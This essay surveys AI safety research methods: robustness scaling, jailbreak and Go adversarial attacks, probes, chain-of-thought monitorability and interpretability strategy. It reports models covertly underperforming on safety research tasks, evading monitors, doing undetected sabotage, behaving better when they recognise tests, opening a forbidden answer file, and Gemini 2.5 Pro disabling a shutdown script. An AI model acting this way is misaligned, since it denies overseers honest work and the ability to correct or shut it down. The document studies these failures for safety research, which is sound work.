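### A failure without a known cause

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without saying so. The company did not find the exact cause.

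Suppose a model attempts the same 200 coding tasks twice, once with a note that they are for safety research and once with a note that they are for an ordinary product. It completes 90 tasks with the product note and 60 with the safety note. Only the note changed, so the developer has good evidence that the safety note lowers performance, but still doesn't know why. The model might object to some of the work, or its training might have rewarded careful work less often on tasks that looked like safety research.

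The developer could try to tell these explanations apart by retraining from an earlier version with one group of training tasks removed at a time. That would be expensive, and the cause may be spread over many groups. Until someone finds the cause, the developer can measure the gap and train the model to reduce it, but a smaller gap on these 200 tasks wouldn't prove that the behaviour had also stopped outside them.

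### How far to trust a case report

Published cases are a selected sample. If a company uses a tool in 50 investigations, finds the right cause in five, and publishes only those five, readers see a perfect record for a tool that worked 10% of the time. Audits of planted faults are better evidence of a tool's reliability because researchers count every attempt. Case reports are more useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen outside an experiment designed to produce it.

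A thorough search helps show how unusual a case is. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records and missed a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. The incidents still aren't typical of ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. Anthropic's alignment researchers similarly say that the importance of a striking audit result depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real deployment.

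Hindsight bias is a bigger risk with tools that produce a lot of text. An autoencoder can produce hundreds of words about every token, so an investigator who already knows the cause will probably find a passage that fits it. Investigators can guard against this by writing down their explanation and its predictions before they look for confirmation. They can also give the same case to colleagues who don't have the tool. Outside review helps too. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to its records and staff so that METR can conduct its own investigation.

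Interventions also need care. A pasted marker can leave a visible edge, so DeGrave and colleagues compared pasted markers with random patches. Anthropic warns that its edited records can't perfectly reproduce the original setting, and that a model restarted halfway through a bad run may continue what it was already doing.

A repair can serve as a final test of the diagnosis only if engineers change one thing at a time, and they often have good reasons to change several. When a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during internal use, OpenAI paused access. It then added new tests, further alignment training, monitoring of whole runs and more control for users before restoring limited access. If failures become rarer after several changes like these, users are safer, but engineers can't tell from the result which change was responsible.

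## Experiments on how results change as models grow more capable

A repair that works may not last, because developers keep replacing their models. Some faults shrink as models grow more capable, even without safety research, while others persist or get worse. Researchers can look for these patterns by running the same test on many existing models of different ability.

### Which safety scores rise with general ability

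Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for about 20 safety benchmarks. They first gave each language model a single score for general ability, based on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They put the results in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard method, principal component analysis, then found the weights $PC_1$ that best captured how the models differed. The capability score of model $i$ is a weighted sum of its results:

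$$\text{Score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

If there were only two benchmarks, each weighted 0.71, a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.42. The single score accounted for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, so it leaves out some real differences.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical, about 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For five models, swapping the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth gives 80%. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates as strongly with capability measures little that capability benchmarks don't already measure.

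| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | It answers language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
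| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

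The way researchers calculate a score can create the problem. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, combines two quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a(c) - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[a(c)(1 - a(c))\right]$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $a(c)$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Since lower scores are better, the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

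A high correlation between capability and benchmark scores suggests that a problem will shrink as models improve, provided the benchmark measures the problem properly. It doesn't prove that capability is the cause, since the developers of the strongest models may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants. The correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7%, so assistant training can't be the whole explanation. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show how fast a problem is shrinking or whether the best model is good enough to deploy.

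Low correlations are just as easy to overinterpret. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. If capability and jailbreak resistance were unrelated, a sample of 26 models would still produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the −31.4% for jailbreaks more than one time in ten. The result is therefore good evidence that capability alone didn't protect those models, but weak evidence that it made them easier to jailbreak.

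These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest were in the class of Llama 3 70B. Developers have since trained models harder to resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and significantly more robust to jailbreaks and prompt injections. OpenAI credits new safety training for the gain against jailbreaks, so the same analysis might now find a positive correlation that capability didn't cause. The GPT-6.2 models lost some resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests that the improvement isn't automatic. The strong negative correlation for dangerous knowledge has held up better. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack capability, so it needed stronger safeguards.

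### Larger models with and without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models within families that differ mainly in size, because comparing models from different developers can't separate the effect of size from that of training. They took ten models from Pythia, an open family built for research, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and turned them into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. They also tested models from the newer Qwen2.5 family. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so that lack of ability wasn't mistaken for lack of robustness.

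Size alone did not consistently protect models from attack. On film reviews, one automated attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds of attack and retraining cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall.

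Larger models also coped better when the attack changed slightly. The attacks used in training added text at the end of the input. When the text was inserted 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones hardly improved with further training. When it was inserted at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack.

To compare costs, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

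$$A = k D^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation, $D$ is the defender's, and $k$ and $s$ depend on the model. For every model they studied in this comparison, $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who doubled spending would force the attacker to spend only 1.41 times as much. An attacker who also doubled spending would then succeed more often than before.

Larger models had a higher $k$, so attacks on them required more compute from the start. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues, but they are projecting from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters. The equation also leaves out that a defender trains a model once, while the attacks in these experiments had to be computed separately for each input.

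*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes and found that the benefit of size depended on the kind of attack. It also found that models became less safe after two late stages of training, one based on examples of preferred answers and the other on rewards for answers that a program can check. The paper suggests this happened because the preferred answers included few attacks and because simple right-or-wrong rewards can weaken careful refusals. Training that makes a model more useful can therefore reduce its robustness even when its size stays the same.

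### More time to reason

Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects a model from attack. They used two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks.

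In many tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer. In one, a model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. With enough reasoning, the instructions stopped working in most settings. Longer reasoning usually improves ordinary accuracy as well, whereas adversarial training often reduces it.

A little extra reasoning occasionally made attacks more successful. When the attacker wanted the model to multiply the correct answer to a mathematics problem by seven, the attack failed at the lowest reasoning setting, apparently because the model hadn't reasoned enough to follow the attacker's pattern. As reasoning increased, the attack's success rate rose at first and then fell.

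Forty human red teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 16 or 17 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The benefit of going from the lowest level to the highest is believable, but each average came from only 20 successful prompts, which is too few to show a smooth improvement.

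Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker could turn a request for help with hiding wrongdoing into a general question about online privacy. Answering that question might still help a wrongdoer without breaking any rule. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader's standard of harm and the model's own policy. That may be right, but a permitted answer can still give a user dangerous information.

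According to the paper, a model that resists attacks must tell instructions apart from other text, have clear rules to follow, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. The experiments test only the last of these. One attack made o1-mini reason less, which removed some of the protection that reasoning gives, though a monitor could at least detect an unusually short chain of thought.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. On this account, a model that is already fairly robust gains more from reasoning than a fragile one does, so longer reasoning would add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

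### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go lets researchers test systems far beyond human ability, because KataGo, the strongest open Go program, is much better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacking program could make only legal moves, but the researchers could run KataGo's network as often as they liked during training.

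An adversarial Go program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs. It had learned to exploit one weakness: KataGo builds a large ring of stones and does not detect that the ring is about to be captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and sometimes detected the threat only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

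Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations, which is loosely comparable to a language model's reasoning. More searching helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million search steps per move, which could take over an hour on a good home computer.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker then almost always lost, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case its design had caused the weakness.

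| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions and newer attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the winning attacks in the table were variations on the ring. A person can easily see what these attacks have in common, but KataGo's training on some rings didn't carry over reliably to others. The December 2023 version had a second, unrelated weakness, which another attacker exploited to win 91% of games at 512 steps.

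The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining KataGo to resist known ones, so faster ways of finding attacks might allow a stronger defence.

These games disprove the idea that a sufficiently capable system must also be robust. KataGo became strong by playing against copies of itself, and those games rarely produced the positions that attackers used to beat it. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because the rules are fixed, an attacker has few options on each turn, and playing well means preparing for an opponent. Language models learn from much more varied data, so the experiments don't show that they have an equally severe weakness, but strong average performance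 can't rule one out.

### What is known about probes

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on a ring with those on an almost identical position where one changed stone broke the ring. A few components in the 26th layer responded very differently, and adversarial training had changed the same components. Researchers can study these components further, but the finding didn't provide a repair that withstood new attacks.

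There is much less evidence on whether probes get better or worse with model size than there is on attacks. The probes that Roy and colleagues tested beat the model's own confidence only in the two smallest of seven models. This could be because confidence becomes more informative as models grow, rather than because probes get worse. The models also came from different families, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

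Sadhu and colleagues tested how well a simple probe transfers to new kinds of data, using a 1-billion-parameter model and 11 collections of examples about legal compliance, professional rules or harmful content. When they held out one collection and built the probe from the other ten, its average AUROC on the missing collection was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for a probe built from that collection. When they held out all the compliance data or all the safety data, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Alarm thresholds transferred even less well, with false positive rates of 77% to 94% when a fixed threshold was carried over to a new subject.

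A larger model might represent harmfulness more generally, which would help a probe transfer, but it might also represent more distinctions that the probe's training examples don't cover. Howe and colleagues found that their larger classifiers generalised better to a slightly changed attack, but they had retrained the whole model, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged. A direct test would fit the same kind of probe to every model size in one family and measure each probe on the same unfamiliar data.

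### Written reasoning that reveals less

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought depend on the model writing down what matters. GPT-6 Astra does this less reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

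The size of the change depends on the measure. Forkast reports that Astra's score for controlling its reasoning was 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths. Comparing models at the same output length matters because a more capable model may write less. If a model can work out an answer entirely in its activations, its text need not contain the steps, even when there is no intent to hide them.

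Astra was safer than Sol on other measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The evasion tests mostly measured what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. But a model could also receive fewer flags because it reveals less. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

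Greater capability may not be the cause of the loss of legibility. Forkast attributes the loss to a design called recurrent depth, which lets a model do more internal processing before it writes each word. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this explanation. If Forkast is right, the loss comes from a design choice that another developer could avoid, perhaps by accepting lower performance.

Anthropic's models show a related trend in evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools searched audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold for this, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of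 whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a developer can't correct the audit's results for evaluation awareness.

### Trends that reversed

Early trends can mislead, as they did on TruthfulQA. When Lin and colleagues introduced the benchmark, larger models generally gave less truthful answers, and Howe and colleagues cite that result as a case of scale making a problem worse. By 2024, however, Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did better on it, even among base models. What ANLI measures may also have changed. Its scores now mostly follow general ability, but Ren and colleagues think it could have measured a distinct kind of robustness in earlier models.

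Extrapolating favourable trends is just as risky. The projected advantage for defenders depends on attacks requiring ever more resources as models grow well beyond 12 billion parameters, and a more efficient attack could cancel the gain. The evidence on written reasoning is weaker still, because it covers only two models, Astra and Sol, and OpenAI changed several things between them, including the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning. A later model could be easier to monitor than Astra, or could do nearly all its reasoning without writing it down.

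## How to choose near-term work that will still matter

Many researchers care most about future models but can experiment only on current ones. Jacob Steinhardt has argued that new behaviours appear as models grow, so a fault that matters later may be absent from every model they can test now. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists evaluation awareness, reward hacking and hints of scheming among the behaviours that models now show but earlier ones didn't.

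Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika advised researchers in 2022 to judge safety work by its effect on extreme risks and its side effects on capabilities. Suppose one method cuts a model's dangerous errors by 30%, but only by making the model better at everything, while another cuts them by 10% without changing its general ability. Developers have commercial reasons to find the first method anyway, so a safety researcher probably adds more by working on the second.

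Interpretability can have such side effects too. In one project that Google DeepMind researchers supervised, an ordinary language model wrote the text, and a reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This suggests that training for reasoning partly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, which is useful to know but might also help someone train reasoning models more cheaply.

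### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim at reverse-engineering, which means working out the complete algorithm that a network's parameters carry out. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the team's move to problems it can test on current models. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The goal is for very advanced AI to turn out well, and research should pay off within about ten years. Work that pays off in two to five years is especially valuable, because such systems could arrive that soon.
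2. Current models misbehave in interesting enough ways to stand in for later ones.
3. Researchers easily fool themselves, so they need an objective measure of progress.
4. Partial understanding is already useful, while near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far off.

The team starts from a goal for future models, such as stopping them from acting differently when tested. It then picks a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develops new ones only if those fail.

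The team learned the third premise from its work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few dictionary items. The designs improved on this measure, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would make possible. The team had also made a testable prediction, that probes built on these readable items would work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly proved wrong.

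The team's main success story comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic counteracted this with a steering vector. In its simplest form, the method is

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

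Here $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are the model's activations on two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test. During the audit, researchers replace each activation $h$ with $h'$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When researchers subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. A vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders didn't beat it.

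The 8% figure needs a check, because subtracting $v$ could create the fault it seems to reveal if $v$ also contains something related to good behaviour. Google DeepMind considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of the task. Researchers could subtract random vectors of the same length for comparison. They could also subtract $v$ in conversations the model already treats as real, where the subtraction should change very little.

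Another proxy task is like the worst case of the scanner-mark problem. Every training example contains a misleading cue, and researchers must stop the model from learning it without changing the data. If all the pneumonia scans had the mark and none of the healthy ones did, reweighting the examples couldn't help. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang found a method that requires researchers to know which concept is unwanted. During training, it removes the part of the activations representing that concept, so the model can't learn to rely on it.

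Researchers can sometimes address a model's unsafe behavior with simple methods, without examining its activations. In a test that involved solving math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it couldn't reconcile finishing the problems with shutting down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

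A proxy can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly say they intend to lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceives strategically.

Another objection is that important discoveries tend to come from curiosity, and that few scientists could have justified theirs in advance by pointing to a payoff within ten years. The Sonnet 4.5 result partly supports this, because it began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during the research. Google DeepMind's team allows for curiosity but recommends a time limit, after which researchers should look for a task that could prove them wrong. The team aims for two weeks, though it accepts that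 the best length varies. It also concedes that such limits matter less for Lindsey's team, which is among the first to examine each new Claude model and is likely to find something. The Sonnet 4.5 result, the best example of pragmatic research, therefore supports testing an idea on a real task more strongly than it supports choosing the task first.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had also begun to put more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously focused mainly on fully explaining how models work, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact.

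Written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported a similar change with GPT-6 Astra. This makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Recent incidents, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, also make interpretability more urgent, because investigators often need to know what a model represented when it acted, and the public needs an explanation it can follow.

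The difficulty of the old goal, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, also played a part. Translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its live monitors on such translations, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The team will continue some basic research on model cognition, at several levels of abstraction, and on generalisation, which here means how training affects a model's behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. Generalisation bears directly on safety because developers want to predict what a change in training will do before they make it.

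The agreement between the two laboratories is some evidence, since both had invested heavily in the ambitious approach. But they used many of the same tools and read each other's results, so their conclusions are not independent. They may also find different methods simplest. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour, but this would be less reliable on a model that does more of its reasoning internally.

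### The ambitious case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest argument for deep understanding in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He begins with the fact that nobody programs a language model's behaviour. Developers set the conditions for training and the mechanisms emerge, so a model can develop faults that nobody intended or predicted. Testers can't trust a model's answers if they suspect it of deception, and they can find jailbreaks only by trying them.

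Amodei concludes that developers need to see inside their models. He wants something like a medical MRI scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including some that no one had thought to test for. Sharkey and colleagues have a similar but stricter aim, defining understanding as the ability to predict a model's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. No collection of proxy tasks provides that ability, because each task covers a problem that somebody has already identified.

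The weakest premise is that researchers will understand models in time. In 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had also found only about 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less.

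Amodei doesn't treat the race between interpretability and model intelligence as all or nothing. He thinks progress could help even before researchers can fully explain a model. He and the pragmatists both want partial results that help diagnose faults, and they differ mainly over how much effort should go into a complete explanation.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire gave the ambitious side new hope by arguing that individual neurons are far more readable than researchers had believed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main estimates in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

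Some well-known neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things may have been misdescribed. Researchers had long cited a neuron in an image network that seemed to respond to both cats and cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. A neuron in a large language model responded to the letters "pr", strings of scrambled web code and some Bengali, but the code and the Bengali turned out to stand for words containing "pr". Cammarata also argues that mapping a whole network may be easier than finding one vague concept such as deception, because each neuron researchers identify narrows down what its neighbours could be doing.

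Mowshowitz considers this important work but thinks some of the excitement went too far, and warns against treating 90% as a like-for-like improvement on an earlier figure of 1.7%. Explaining individual neurons also doesn't yet explain a model's behaviour. If 3% of neurons remain unexplained and a behaviour depends on 100 neurons picked at random, the chance that all 100 have an explanation is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. The chance is higher if real computations rely mostly on the clearer neurons, which they may, but nobody can assume that a dangerous one does.

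### Objections to both approaches

Some people doubt that interpretability alone will ever reliably detect a deceptive model. Interpretability tools make mistakes even when the model isn't trying to evade them, and training could push a model towards computations that the tools misrepresent. These problems remain even if, as supporters of interpretability often argue, a deceptive model could control its words much more easily than its internal computations.

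Proving that a fault is absent is even harder. Developers could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a secret phrase. If researchers then train a sparse autoencoder on conversations without the phrase, its dictionary may contain no feature for the bad behaviour, because the behaviour never occurred in those conversations. A search of the dictionary would then miss the fault.

A tool with these weaknesses can still be valuable if it catches cases that other tools miss. Suppose ordinary tests of behaviour catch 80 of 100 deceptive models, and an interpretability tool catches 50. If 10 of those 50 are among the 20 that the ordinary tests missed, using both catches 90. If all 50 are among the 80, the tool adds nothing. A developer who compares only the totals, 80 and 50, could therefore drop a useful tool or keep a useless one.

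An older objection to interpretability is that simpler methods can usually achieve the same practical goals. Much of the evidence from audits supports this, as does the success of reading Gemini's chain of thought. Sonnet 4.5 is a good counterexample. The obvious alternative to interpretability was to write tests that the model couldn't recognise, but Google DeepMind considers such realistic test data very difficult to produce.

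Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that a metric will gradually replace understanding as the goal. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort. If researchers judge that work only by whether it improved a safety score, they will drop methods that taught them a lot but scored lower than a clever prompt, and the methods they keep may have little to do with understanding.

The critics' example is natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a particular statement, so the autoencoders' descriptions of activations don't explain a mechanism. The descriptions are also sometimes false, so a monitor can't simply trust them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and their auditing agents outperformed the baselines. These results are a decent reply to the second objection and support using the descriptions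 as leads, but the critics are right that the descriptions aren't mechanistic explanations.

A proxy task can also measure understanding directly, by requiring a prediction that people would be unlikely to get right without it. For instance, some researchers claimed that a language model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and other researchers can test this prediction. The worry about metrics is much weaker for such tasks than for tasks that reward only a higher detection rate.

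### Six tests for a project

Supporters of either approach could accept the six practical requirements for a project listed below. They follow from these arguments and from how earlier methods failed.

A project needs a strong baseline. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. If an investigator checks 5,000 dictionary items for a link with cheating and accepts any link that chance would produce 1% of the time, they should expect about 50 false links.

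Running the method on a random network guards against this, but researchers should also compare the method with the best simple alternative. Shone and Dunlap's neuron-based detectors would have looked much more useful if they had compared them only with keyword searches, and not with trained classifiers. Where two methods could run together, researchers should test the combination too.

Second, the test data should differ from the training data in a way that is likely to occur in deployment, such as data from a new hospital, real messages instead of invented ones, or harmless questions about a dangerous subject.

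Researchers should also test the method against an adaptive opponent, which may be the model itself. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) describes how Goodfire now uses probes in training to reward models for reaching an answer in the right way as well as for getting it right. In one experiment, models solved mathematics puzzles with access to an answer file they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its technique sharply reduces cheating and could also discourage medical-image models from relying on misleading clues.

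Training of this kind can lower a probe's score either by stopping the model from cheating or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the cheating. In the puzzle experiment, researchers can tell which happened by checking whether the model opened the file. Deception often leaves no such record, so researchers would need a second detector that is not used in training, and should be suspicious if the two detectors begin to disagree.

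Results should hold up across model sizes. Goodfire has tested its technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the probes more accurate. A team could test this by measuring how well the method works on several sizes of model from one family, writing down a prediction for the largest before running it. The trend can't show how well the method would detect a behaviour that hasn't appeared at any size, as Steinhardt's argument implies, but researchers can plant such a behaviour in each model and see whether the method finds it.

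The method shouldn't rely on the model's cooperation. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings from matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where staff first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misaligned. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The model may have found the tasks dubious and avoided refusing openly. In either case, a monitor that depends on an honest written account from the model fails.

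Neither comparing matched tasks nor using a probe requires the model to be honest. Natural language autoencoders are harder to classify, because the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the one under investigation. It might share some of that model's faults, although its later training rewards only accurate reconstruction.

Finally, a method must be efficient enough for its intended use. A monitor that checks every message must add very little computation, while an audit before release can take days. If a method has no plausible way of becoming efficient enough for either, the project should at least teach researchers something they could use in a more efficient method.

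An early project needn't pass all six tests, but its designers should know which ones it fails and have some idea of how a later version could pass them. A method can pass all six and still be unimportant, so Hendrycks and Mazeika's question about extreme risks comes first.

### Pixel defences and activation probes

Defences against small pixel changes and probes on activations make a useful comparison, because researchers have tested both extensively.

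| Test | Pixel defences | Activation probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong baseline | Much better than no defence under attack, usually worse on ordinary images | Close to much costlier monitors in some products, but no better than counting words on some test sets |
| Realistic shift | Weak, because real changes are often larger | Weak without suitable training examples |
| Adaptive opponent | Partial protection, measured with strong attacks | Weak, because rewritten requests often get through |
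| Trend across model sizes | Larger networks can help, at a high cost | Mostly unknown |
| No reliance on cooperation | Passes | Passes unless training has altered the activations |
| Affordable cost | Expensive to train, or to run in the case of smoothing | Passes easily |

Defences against small pixel changes do worst on the realistic shift. Applying this test in 2018 would have given researchers reason to study larger changes, such as a rotated picture or a printed mark, well before Hendrycks and colleagues urged it in 2021.

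The research still gave the field a precise definition of worst-case error and the habit of attacking a defence with full knowledge of how it works. Nasr and colleagues later used the same approach to break defences for language models. The test methods transferred to new systems much better than the defences did, so a project may be worth doing for its way of measuring a problem even if its solution doesn't last.

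Probes have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They take little compute and don't depend on what a model writes, but they are easy to fool. Google's work on Gemini showed that a probe too inaccurate to act alone can still work well as part of a cascade, so probes needn't be robust to be useful now. Whether they will still be useful on later models depends on how they perform in the rows where they are weak or untested. We would learn much more about that from harder test data, attackers who know about the probe and comparisons across model sizes than from another small gain on familiar data.

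A team building a probe for covert underperformance like Astra's needs training data that includes safety tasks the model did properly and product tasks it did badly. If the data only contrasted poor work on safety tasks with good work on product tasks, the probe could score very well just by detecting that a task concerns safety, which is the same problem as the scanner mark. The labels also need to come from grading the work, not from the model's account of it.

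The team could train the probe on coding sessions and test it on written reports, then instruct the model to hide its poor effort and test again. It should repeat the experiment on models of at least three sizes. It could use two baselines, a program that counts words in the transcript and a second attempt at the same task under a different description. If repeating one task in 50 finds as many problems as the probe at a similar cost, the team should do that instead of using the probe.
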